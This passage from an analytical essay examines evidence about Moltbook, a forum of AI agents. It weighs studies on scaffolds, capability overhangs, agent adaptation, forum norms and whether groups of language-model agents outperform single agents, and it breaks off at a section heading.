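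In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues compared gains of this kind by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the scaffold. For example, suppose that ten times as much training compute raises a model's test score by 10 points, and a new scaffold raises it by 7. The scaffold is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about five. Most of the improvements they surveyed, which included better prompts and tools as well as scaffolds, were equivalent to more than five times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. The figures describe the models of 2023, and each applies only to the test used to measure it, since a web browser might help a lot on a quiz about current events but not at all in algebra.

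Sometimes an improvement comes from both the model and the scaffold. For example, an old model might complete 10% of a set of tasks with an old scaffold and 25% with a new one, while a new model completes 30% with the old scaffold and 60% with the new one. The total gain is 50 percentage points. The new model alone accounts for 20 and the new scaffold alone for 15. The other 15 appear only when the two are used together.

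METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model before testing it. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model can do with good tools, but it means that a rise in METR's time horizons reflects some change in scaffolds as well as better models.

### Testing two models in two settings

The most direct way to separate the effect of a better model from that of a new setting is to vary them independently. For Moltbook, an investigator could test a 2024 model and Opus 4.5, each in a conversation between two agents and in a private copy of the forum. The investigator would give both models the same scaffold and a neutral prompt, and run each of the four combinations many times. The behaviour needs a definition that anyone can apply, such as founding a religion that at least one other agent joins and that is still active a week later.

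| Old model, old setting | New model, old setting | Old model, new setting | New model, new setting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | An old ability that few people had noticed |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | The setting brought out an ability that the old model already had |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | The new model is better, and the setting made little difference |
| No | No | No | Yes | The behaviour needs both the new model and the new setting |
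| No | No | No | No | The original display depended on something missing from the test, such as an owner's help |

Results will be percentages, and a religion that lasts a week in 5% of runs is not clearly a success or a failure. The result is also ambiguous if only the new model succeeds, and only in the new setting. The model may have become more general, or it may have improved just enough at writing forum posts to keep a thread going. To find out which, the investigator has to test both models in several other unfamiliar settings, such as running a shop or settling a dispute. If the new model does better in most of them, it is probably more general.

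Moltbook supplied only one of the four combinations of old or new model and old or new setting, which was new models in a new setting. The conversations between two Claudes about bliss suggest how an older model behaves in an older setting, though the scaffold and prompt were different. The most useful missing test would put an older model on the forum, and it gets harder to run every year. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-3, would have needed major scaffold changes.

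### Why steady progress can look sudden

If the older model does succeed on the forum, the display revealed a capability overhang, and the size of the surprise depends partly on how long the ability went unused. Suppose the length of task that agents can handle doubles every four months, and nobody tries them in some line of work for a year. The first person to try will find that they can handle tasks eight times as long as they could a year earlier. This looks like a leap to everyone else, although the models improved at a steady rate. Once people are using the ability, later gains come only as fast as the models improve, so a forecaster who draws a trend line through the leap will greatly overestimate future progress.

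Steady improvement can also take an agent past the point where it becomes useful. If a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 12% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Users may ignore the 90% agent and rely on the 99% one, so adoption can jump even when reliability improves gradually.

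Much of the leap on Moltbook was in public attention, since Chirper.ai had already run a social network of AI agents for months. But underlying progress can also speed up, so not every surprise is an overhang. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for changes of pace on four measures of ability. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three, including METR's time horizon, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. To tell whether a sudden display reflects a real acceleration, researchers can test successive models on the same tasks with the same scaffold and check whether the scores also jump.

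## Testing whether the agents adapted to the setting

The third check is whether the agents changed their behaviour in response to the setting and to one another. An agent can do something no older model could do without adapting. When it joins a forum, it may already be able to do everything it will do there, and it may behave the same way on its last day as on its first.

### Skill at a task and learning a new one

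The AI researcher François Chollet set out the distinction behind this check in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill is how well a system does at a particular task. Intelligence, as Chollet defines it, is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it started with (its priors) and the practice it has had (its experience). Developers can raise skill at almost any one task by supplying more of either, so a high score means little until we know what went into it. Chollet's full definition uses algorithmic information theory, but for a single task the core of it is roughly a ratio:

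efficiency ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system has already encountered. An agent that learns an unfamiliar forum's customs from 10 posts is more efficient than one that needs 1,000. If an agent had already read about those customs in training, its good behaviour would be almost no evidence that it had adapted, because the task required no generalisation.

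Chollet also distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. *Local generalisation* means handling new examples of a known task, as a spam filter does with new email. *Broad generalisation* means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations nobody foresaw, as a robot would if it could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. *Extreme generalisation* means handling unfamiliar kinds of task that share only abstract features with anything met before. Chollet adds that a situation should be new to the developer as well as to the system, because a developer who anticipated it may have built in the answer.

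By this standard, most of what the agents wrote on Moltbook needed only local generalisation. The models had been trained on a great deal of Reddit, so a fluent thread about consciousness closely resembled text they had already seen. The training text could not contain Moltbook's own history, such as which agents kept their promises or which remedy for spam had failed the day before, so an agent could learn this only on the site. Evidence of adaptation therefore has to come from changes over time, and the quality of a single post is nearly irrelevant.

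Chollet's ARC-AGI tests try to measure learning. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things, then use what it has learned on harder levels. The score for a level is the number of moves a person needs divided by the number the agent needs, squared, so an agent that takes ten times as many moves gets 1%. At launch, people could finish every game and the leading models scored below 1%. Much stronger models have come out since, so that figure should not be used to describe current models. It does show that models could write fluent forum posts while being very inefficient at learning an unfamiliar game.

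### Unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2021, tests whether agents can adapt to unfamiliar partners, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test because it has no other players. Developers first train a group of agents together in a simulated world, for example one where all the agents harvest the same apples and the trees die if they pick too many. The testers then put some of those agents into the same world with partners they have never met, whose behaviour the testers chose beforehand. The trained agents are the majority in some of the 80 or so scenarios and the minority in others. Their score is the average reward per trained agent. Because the world stays the same, the testers can attribute a fall in reward to the new partners. Agents that did well with their training partners often did much worse with strangers.

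Moltbook looks less demanding by this standard. Many of its agents ran on Claude, so they were often talking to closely related models. Melting Pot's agents learn to get along with copies of themselves in training, before the test starts.

The Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024 applied the same idea to language-model agents. Concordia is a Google DeepMind program in which one language model acts as a game master and describes in plain words what happens when the agents act. Contestants wrote the scaffolds, and the organisers ran them in situations such as haggling, choosing a pub with friends and organising workers. Some of the partners and situations were new to the contestants. Reporting the results, Smith and colleagues (2025) found large gaps between what the agents could do and what reliable cooperation would require, especially where an agent had to persuade others or enforce a norm.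 Agents would need those skills to spread a religion or run a spam patrol. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the contest's design is now more useful than its scores.

Even a high score in such a contest would not show that an agent had learned, since an agent that copes with a stranger at the first meeting may simply have good default behavior. To see learning, the tester has to watch several rounds, as in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), where agents repeatedly guessed positions in search of the highest payoff. The language-model agents copied one another more than human participants did, but their copying had little to do with whether it raised their payoff. The correlation between an agent's rate of copying and its payoff was 0.87 to 0.90 for two standard search algorithms, but only 0.25 for the default language-model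 agent. Squaring these numbers gives the share of the variation in payoff that is associated with copying, which is about 80% for the algorithms and 6% for the language model.

Crowds of agents can very quickly settle on a common way of doing things without having found out whether it works.

### Did votes change what the agents wrote?

The studies of Moltbook give opposite answers. Li and colleagues, a different team from the author of the timing test, studied 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents up to 8 February. They wanted to find *socialisation*, which they define as a change in behaviour caused by sustained interaction, over and above any drift that would have happened anyway. They converted each post into a list of numbers so that posts with similar meanings lay close together, and then took each agent's posts in blocks of, for example, ten. In every block they picked out the best-received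 30% and the worst-received 30%, and calculated how far the next block moved towards the first group and away from the second:

net progress = [d(next, low) − d(now, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(now, high)]

Here *d* is the distance between the average meanings of two sets of posts. If the next block is 0.05 further from the unpopular posts and 0.03 closer to the popular ones, net progress is 0.08. To see what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the votes within each block and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were nearly the same, and both centred on zero. After an agent commented on a post, its own posts also moved no closer to that post than to random posts from the same day.

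Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents until the end of February and concluded that the agents respond strongly to social reward. They compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted one. Among the agents with the most karma, the site's running total of approval, about 60% of posts came after that peak. Of 9,214 agents with a usable profile and enough posts, 71% wrote posts that resembled their stated persona less after the peak, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

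The first of these results needs a baseline. If votes had no effect, an agent's most popular post would be equally likely to fall anywhere in its history, and the average share of its *n* posts that came after the peak would be (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). That is 33% for three posts, 38% for four, and close to 50% for a long history. In *MoltNet* the share falls to about 35% by the middle of the karma ranking, which is what agents with three or four posts would show if they ignored votes.

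The 60% at the top exceeds the baseline, but declining attention per post could explain it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that after Moltbook told agents to check in every 30 minutes, posts multiplied faster than comments, so the proportion of posts receiving any comment fell from 90% to 32%. An agent that posted steadily all month would probably have had its most successful post early and written most of its posts afterwards, whether or not it was interested in being popular.

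The drift away from personas has the same weakness. Feng and colleagues' own data show agents' similarity to their profiles falling from 0.509 to 0.476 during their first week, a comparison that doesn't involve votes. And 57% of all posts in the data were snippets of code for minting a token called mbc-20, which don't resemble anybody's persona. If an agent started minting after its best post, it would look as if success had changed it. Oddly, pairing activity with a random agent's profile gave a median similarity of 0.49, higher than either figure in the before-and-after comparison, so the two calculations may not have used comparable text. A simple control would be to pick a random post from each agent's history, treat it as the peak, and see whether similarity falls just as much.

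Li and colleagues did use a control, but their null result isn't conclusive either. Over the longer period that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, 54% of posts received no upvotes, so in many blocks of ten, the "popular" and "unpopular" posts probably differed by at most a vote or two. The agents' checklist also had no step for looking at replies to their own posts until about 1 March, three weeks after Li and colleagues' data end. Many agents had hardly any time to learn. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found that the median account was visibly active for about two and a half minutes in the site's first 12 days.

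Nobody has shown that votes changed what the agents wrote, and for the first month the site gave them little chance to notice the votes. When Moltbook made answering replies to an agent's own posts the top priority, the share of threads in which the author took part stayed at about 13%. That is discouraging, although Zerhoudi and colleagues could observe only four days after the change. It also counts against their conclusion that agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist and then follow it, because answering replies was a step in the checklist and the agents seem to have kept ignoring it.

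### Norms, leaders and conversations

Feng and colleagues also looked for local customs. They grouped the posts in 189 submolts by meaning and had a language model judge whether each group followed a recognisable pattern. In 130 of the submolts, at least one group did. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost the reverse. In their study, 92.5% of communities contained nearly every topic in similar proportions, and the chess community covered other topics but not chess.

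Both can be true, since a submolt may have a common format without a common subject. But a common format is weak evidence of a norm. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 34% of messages in the first three and a half days were exact duplicates, and that seven templates made up 16% of all messages. Fifty copies of one spam post would also form a very uniform group. A custom is a norm only if newcomers pick it up, which we could check by following agents from one submolt to another. This is hard on Moltbook because 86% of the agents in *MoltNet* took part in only one submolt.

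Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the minting in submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were complaints. This shows that the models could recognise a flood of junk and object to it. It doesn't show that they enforced anything, because enforcement should reduce the junk. The clearest reduction came from the site's owners, who added a line to the skill file on 14 February forbidding cryptocurrency promotion in the main community. Such posts there fell from about 24,000 a day to 4,200, but other posting fell too, so cryptocurrency's share only dropped from 40.5% to 35.7%.

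The studies also seem to disagree about leaders. Li and colleagues drew a network of who replied to whom for each day and ranked the agents by how much attention they received from others who were also receiving attention. A handful of agents stood out every day, but the names kept changing. They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received any comment, and only one received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed. By contrast, *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) found a tight core of about 360 of the 39,924 accounts (0.9%).

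The difference comes mostly from method. Sodano and colleagues pooled the whole period into one network. If a different agent dominates the site on each of ten days, the pooled network has ten hubs, while the daily networks have no lasting leader. The accounts that did most to hold the pooled network together also commented on the most agents, and the site's busiest commenter, who wrote about 121,000 comments, sounds more like a spammer than a leader.

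Nearly everyone who measured conversation found little of it. Holtz reports that 93.5% of comments received no reply, and Zerhoudi and colleagues that 91% of authors never commented in their own threads. The estimates of how often agents answered one another vary widely, though:

| Study | Period | What counted as contact | Contacts that went both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | Replies to posts and comments | 19.7% |
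| Price and colleagues | First 12 days | Comments directly on posts | About 1% |
| Feng and colleagues | First month | Comments between pairs of agents | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | First 40 days | Interactions between pairs of agents | 3.3% |

Holtz's figure probably stands out because the site was still small, with about 6,000 active agents, so any two of them were more likely to meet twice. Price and colleagues' figure is the lowest partly because their data left out replies to comments, where a conversation would happen. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite figures of 22% to 60% for human platforms.

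*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has by far the longest record, with 4.2 million posts by about 185,000 active agents between January and October. Its agents look much more human. A few posts attract enormous discussions while most attract hardly any, as on Reddit, and the rate of new comments falls with a post's age about as fast as on Twitter. The main exception is upvotes. A discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues also found that only 13% of discussions with 25 or more comments were completely flat, meaning that no comment received a reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 86% of all threads were flat.

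A single low reply rate can produce both of those numbers. If each comment has a 6.5% chance of getting a reply, as in Holtz's data, a thread with two comments stays flat 87% of the time (0.935²) and a thread with 25 comments stays flat 19% of the time (0.935²⁵). Most threads on Moltbook were tiny, so most were flat, and the large ones contained some replies without the agents being any more likely to reply in them.

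Overall statistics that resemble those of a human network are also poor evidence that the agents interact as people do. Holtz points out that short chains of contact between members appear in many networks where nobody is socialising. A feed that shows recent and popular items first can concentrate attention on a few posts, regardless of who is reading it.

One result in the long record bears on whether better models made the agents better at conversation. De Marzo and colleagues took posts from the middle of each month from February to August and measured how long each kept receiving comments. The seven monthly curves were nearly identical, although the best available models improved greatly over that period. This suggests that the agents did not get better at keeping a discussion alive. The result is only suggestive because nobody recorded which models the owners were using, and the number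 of active agents had fallen by more than 90% since the launch.

### Conforming in one session and learning for the next

Much of the remaining conflict disappears if we distinguish between an agent adjusting to its current situation and an agent carrying something over from one session to the next.

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes a case with only the first kind. In June 2026, thousands of agents left notes for one another on a small public wiki. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, but the group developed shared names and a shared way of writing. The researchers could explain most of this with one rule: an agent used a wording with a probability close to that wording's share of what it could see, especially on the page it was editing. The conventions lasted because the pages did,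 and new agents conformed to them almost at once.

The stronger findings in *MoltNet* are mostly of this kind. An agent needs only a feed full of spam to complain about spam. Feng and colleagues also found that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts, but an agent can see the post when it writes a comment. Li and colleagues looked for effects that lasted over the agent's next ten or twenty posts, which would usually require something to survive from one session to another. Both teams' results would be consistent with an agent that picks up the tone of each thread but starts its next session unchanged. The exception is Feng and colleagues' claim that success changed agents' later posts, which does concern lasting change but lacks a control.

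The model itself stays fixed, so any lasting adaptation has to be stored in the agent's files. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no memory that persists between sessions, but OpenClaw does keep memory files. Testing for adaptation therefore means checking whether agents wrote anything useful about Moltbook in those files and read it again later. Agents could also adapt by changing their personality file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that agents on the site followed this file much more than social feedback, and that an agent could rewrite it if its owner allowed.

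Memory does make a difference in *PSPA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate smartphones. Researchers let agents build up experience with a user's tasks, then compared them with agents that had none. Agents with persistent memory improved consistently, while those without it improved little or not at all, and many of them got worse.

To adapt, an agent has to revise its notes as well as keep them, because they go out of date. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) reports on 20 models in 18 environments that changed partway through. Average scores fell by about 36 points between the last task before a change and the first task it affected. The researchers then followed 487 cases in which the agent's notes were correct about everything the change would overturn and about at least one thing that would stay true. The agents in these cases had clearly learned something, but they still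 had to correct the notes that became wrong and leave the others alone. Eudaemon_0, the Moltbook agent that kept bringing up the Islamic idea of sincerity, seems to have had a memory but been unable to revise it.

### Real causes and real effects

Alexander's test on Astral Codex Ten is whether the agents' behavior has effects outside the forum. He imagines a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. At that point it hardly matters whether he is still acting. Similarly, if the dread that agents say they feel about losing their memories leads them to build memory software that other agents start using, calling it role-play explains very little.

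The first half of the test is whether something true about the agent's situation produced the post. For example, an agent should complain more about a project on days when the code is full of bugs. Checking this requires the owner's logs, which none of the large studies of Moltbook had. Their evidence from agents' profiles is unpromising. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 98% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own biography. In *MoltNet*, 5.8% of posts resembled the author's profile closely enough to pass a threshold that 5% of random pairings would also pass. Profiles were almost useless for predicting what agents would post. However, a profile doesn't show what an agent was working on, and an agent described as a poet might have had real bugs to complain about.

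The other half is whether a post changes anything. Alexander included effects on Moltbook itself, such as agents driving out spammers, good ideas spreading, or the wittiest agents gaining lasting status. The later studies found little evidence of any of these. Spam changed more visibly in response to the site's rules than to the agents' complaints, the most widely repeated messages were largely spam templates, and the leading agents changed from day to day. Alexander did find one small success that went beyond talk on the forum. An agent offered a dollar in cryptocurrency for a product review, and at least one other agent seems to have written the review and collected the money.

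That agent may have done something real, but there is no sign that it adapted. A script can empty people's cryptocurrency wallets without learning anything. An agent could also become highly sensitive to its submolt's tastes but have no effect outside it. Alexander's test is a good way to decide whether to take a display seriously. For a takeoff forecast, the interesting case is an agent that passes both halves of the test and then acts on the result, such as one that complains about a tool, chooses a different one for its next project, and finishes sooner.

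### Results that would count as adaptation

A convincing experiment could use a private copy of the forum with a custom that appears nowhere in the training data. For example, every reply might have to begin by naming the last point on which its author changed position. Replies that follow the custom receive upvotes, nobody explains why, and the experimenters check the logs to confirm that the agents have read their votes. A control group receives the same number of upvotes at random. If only the first group comes to follow the custom, its agents learned it from the votes.

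The investigator then has to test whether the lesson lasts by starting each agent in a new session with its memory file intact but no examples on the page. An agent that drops the custom was only conforming to the examples. If an agent keeps the custom, deleting the file should make it stop, which would confirm that the lesson was stored there.

Copying is still a possible explanation if most agents on the forum already follow the custom. So in another version, most of the other agents should follow a custom that loses votes, and a few should follow one that gains them. An agent that copies customs in proportion to how often it sees them will follow the majority, while one that learns from results will follow the minority. Halfway through, the investigator can switch which custom gains votes and see whether the agent revises its note about the custom and keeps its other notes.

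The most informative test would be to move the agent to a second forum with a different invented custom and partners built on other companies' models. Suppose a fresh agent needs 15 posts to learn the new custom and an experienced one needs five. The experienced agent can't have remembered the answer, because the custom is different, so it must have become better at learning how a forum works. That is much closer to what Chollet means by intelligence than writing a manifesto on Moltbook is. The improvement would count even if it consisted only of a few lines in the agent's memory file, such as advice to read the votes before posting. The owner could copy those lines to a thousand other agents in seconds.

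## Checking whether the group could do more than its members

The first three checks all concern what one model or agent can do, but a group of agents might be able to do more than any of them alone. For example, it could copy a lesson to a thousand members in seconds, which no human group can do. If connecting existing agents adds ability, Moltbook could have been real progress even though no model improved that weekend.

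### The social view of the intelligence explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working in shifting combinations, and they call OpenClaw and Moltbook "embryonic glimpses" of it.

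Tabarrok's case for a networked superintelligence was narrower. He said human intelligence had exploded over the last several hundred years because people got smarter as a network, and that machines were now doing the same much faster. The dates support his claim about humans, because a few centuries is too short for brains to have evolved much. Most of what humanity has learned to do since 1700 must therefore have come from people sharing and building on knowledge.

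*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) presents the *patchwork AGI* hypothesis, in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent finds company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. The sign of a patchwork AGI would be that the network routinely solves problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Tomašev and colleagues think it could arrive gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better way of assigning tasks.

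Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, apply a similar idea to a later stage, when each agent already matches a human. Groups of these agents might form fully automated corporations, which would need fewer layers of management because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. But Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to differences between specialists, and they leave open how much near-identical language models can gain from working as a group.

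### Brains or culture

These arguments rely on human history, and people disagree about what it implies for AI. Human brains are only three or four times as big as chimpanzee brains and seem to work in much the same way, yet only humans have built cities and rockets.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes human capability mostly to the individual brain. On this view, a modest change in brain design made humans general reasoners, and their other achievements followed quickly by evolutionary standards. A modest change to an AI system could likewise take it from unimpressive to far beyond human, which would be a fast takeoff. What a forum full of agents does together would hardly matter.

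In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives most of the credit to culture. He argues that without inherited know-how, individual humans are not much more generally intelligent than other apes. He points to European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. He describes a feedback loop in which accumulated know-how favoured bigger brains and better learners, who then accumulated more.

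If Henrich is right, takeoff speed could depend on how fast agents build up knowledge of their own. They might be much faster than people, who have to teach every child from the beginning. But models already have much of the benefit that culture gave humans, because their developers trained them on humanity's accumulated writing. A group of agents therefore has to add something that this training didn't supply. Henrich's loop also changed the learners' brains, whereas what the agents wrote on Moltbook could change their models only if a developer later used it for training.

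Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, drew a different lesson from the same history. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* explains that evolution selects for fitness, which only sometimes means more intelligence. Chimpanzees gained little from being better at science or at passing on technology, so there was little selection for either. When selection for these abilities increased in our ancestors, the abilities improved quickly. AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so Christiano expects no similar change of direction or jump. He also argues that someone will build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and that this version will already transform the world. His takeoff is gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's. Richard Ngo notes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that it would still be much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

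Christiano's argument allows for a jump in abilities that developers have neglected. If developers trained the models used on Moltbook mainly to help one user at a time, they may have neglected the ability to build on other agents' work, much as evolution neglected chimpanzees' ability to develop technology. Agent societies could then improve abruptly once developers start training for teamwork, and the poor cooperation on Moltbook would be weak evidence about how well the next generation will cooperate.

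It's hard to tell from human history whether brains or culture mattered more, because general reasoning and cumulative culture seem to have appeared at about the same time. With AI, an experimenter can keep the model the same and change only the group.

### The equal-compute test

A group counts as doing more than its members if it does better than its best member would with the whole group's computing power. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proposes this standard and includes in the group's total the computing power agents use to write and read each other's messages.

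In *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), five copies of a model debated exam questions for three rounds. They produced 15 answers per question, but they also read one another's messages, so the debate used as much text as about 22 separate answers. A fair test therefore compares the group with one copy that answers each question about 22 times and gives its most common answer as its final answer.

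A group can outperform a single agent just by making more attempts, even if its members don't cooperate. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a computer can check any proof. A hundred agents that never communicate will find at least one proof 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), and so will one agent that makes a hundred independent attempts. Anyone who compares the group with a single attempt will mistake the effect of more attempts for the effect of cooperation.

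When nobody can check the answers, the group can vote. Suppose 101 voters face a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least 51 of them are right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), for *k* = 51 to 101

which is about 98%. But if they all make the same errors, they are always all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 60% of the time. The other 100 voters add nothing.

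### How much similar models add

Moltbook was probably closer to the second case, since most of its agents ran on a few similar models. Different prompts and some randomness would have kept their answers from being identical. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula to estimate how many independent voters a panel of models is worth:

effective voters = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

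Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between two models' errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *φ* was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

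With the same correlation, 101 voters would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, and a million to fewer than 2.6. When three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 65% of the time. The formula is a rough guide to accuracy, but it suggests that correlation would remove most of the improvement from 60% to 98%.

Majority votes also did poorly against the best single model, both in Kohli's tests and in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026):

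| Test | Models voting | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, first set | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Which of two explanations is likelier | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

On the first set, Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On the legal questions, at least one model was right 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more similar errors, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

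Voting also can't produce a correct answer when every member is wrong, because the group's answer is always one of its members' answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this limit for 67 models. On a set of difficult maths problems, all the models were wrong 5.2% of the time, so no way of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. A patchwork AGI has to solve problems that none of its members can solve alone, so it can't work by voting. Its members have to combine partial results into an answer that none of them had.

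### Conversation inside one model

Evans and colleagues also cite experiments, but these studied single models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined the text that reasoning models write before they answer. This text often reads like a conversation, with questions, objections and changes of view. When the researchers trained a model with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting, it began to write this way.

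They then found a feature inside a small model that activates on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They tested the model on 1,024 problems that involved combining a few given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

This is good evidence that something about a conversational style helps a model reason. Part of the reason may be that the strengthened model also checked its work and changed course more often. There was only one agent, so this isn't evidence that a group of agents beats one. If anything, it weakens the case for connecting copies of a model on a forum, since a single copy can already supply its own objections.

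### When teams beat single agents

Many apparent gains from teamwork disappear when the single agent gets more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, in which a team beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, the team lost its advantage when compared with a vote over several attempts by one model. In tests by Choi and colleagues, for example, a single attempt scored 67.0% on average and a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, but a vote over the five agents' answers before the debate scored 74.7%. Across the nine studies, teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than repeated attempts or opponents with a matched budget. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, so this average doesn't show how often teams help in general.

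There is a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compare *C*, everything a single agent has in front of it, with *M*, the messages that agents in a team would write from the same material. If *Y* is the right answer, then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than its source. In their experiments on questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or beat teams with the same amount of reasoning text, except at the smallest budget. With 100 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, too few for much thought, debating teams averaged 37.0% and single agents 29.0%. With 500 tokens, the single agents were slightly ahead, at 39.0% to 38.0%.

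The inequality assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of all the information it is given. Real models lose track of details in long or messy material, and a team that divides up the material may lose fewer. The inequality also doesn't cover cases where each agent has information the others lack.

Whether a team does better than a single agent depends heavily on the kind of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, giving teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and computing power. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every team design did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. These are relative changes, so an 80% improvement could mean a rise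 from 30% to 54%.

The financial result is better evidence for patchwork AGI than the example Tomašev and colleagues give. In their example, each agent has a different tool, and one agent with all the tools might do just as well. In the financial test, Kim, Gu and colleagues gave the single agent and the team the same tools, and the team still did better.

They also found that teams tended to do worse than single agents once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. If that holds, better models will often make teams unnecessary for today's tasks, while teams remain useful for harder ones. The 45% figure is a loose guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results.

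Coding gives teams another advantage, because a proof checker can reject bad work before other agents build on it. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents wrote programs along with proofs that the programs were correct, and a team divided each problem into smaller goals. Spending extra computing power on expanding one team worked better than starting a second, separate attempt, up to about 1,200 model calls. For an agent working step by step, the limit was about 22 calls.

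Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives three conditions under which communication can help: the agents have different information, an outside check can catch mistakes, or the agents run on models that make different errors. Moltbook met the first condition unusually well, because each agent had access to its own owner's files and projects. But it had no reliable check on what agents wrote and relatively little variety in models. Because the agents had so few real exchanges, even their different information could not help much.

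Giving agents different information also doesn't guarantee that the group will do more than its members. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five agents chose among four candidates. The clues they all saw favoured the wrong candidate, while the clues divided among them favoured the right one. A single agent given every clue chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The team, after debating, did so only 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the agents mentioned all their private clues in only 6% of cases. The experiment used a small 2024 model, so current agents might do much better, but it shows that a group can fail to find the right answer even when its members together have the information they need.

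### What organisation adds

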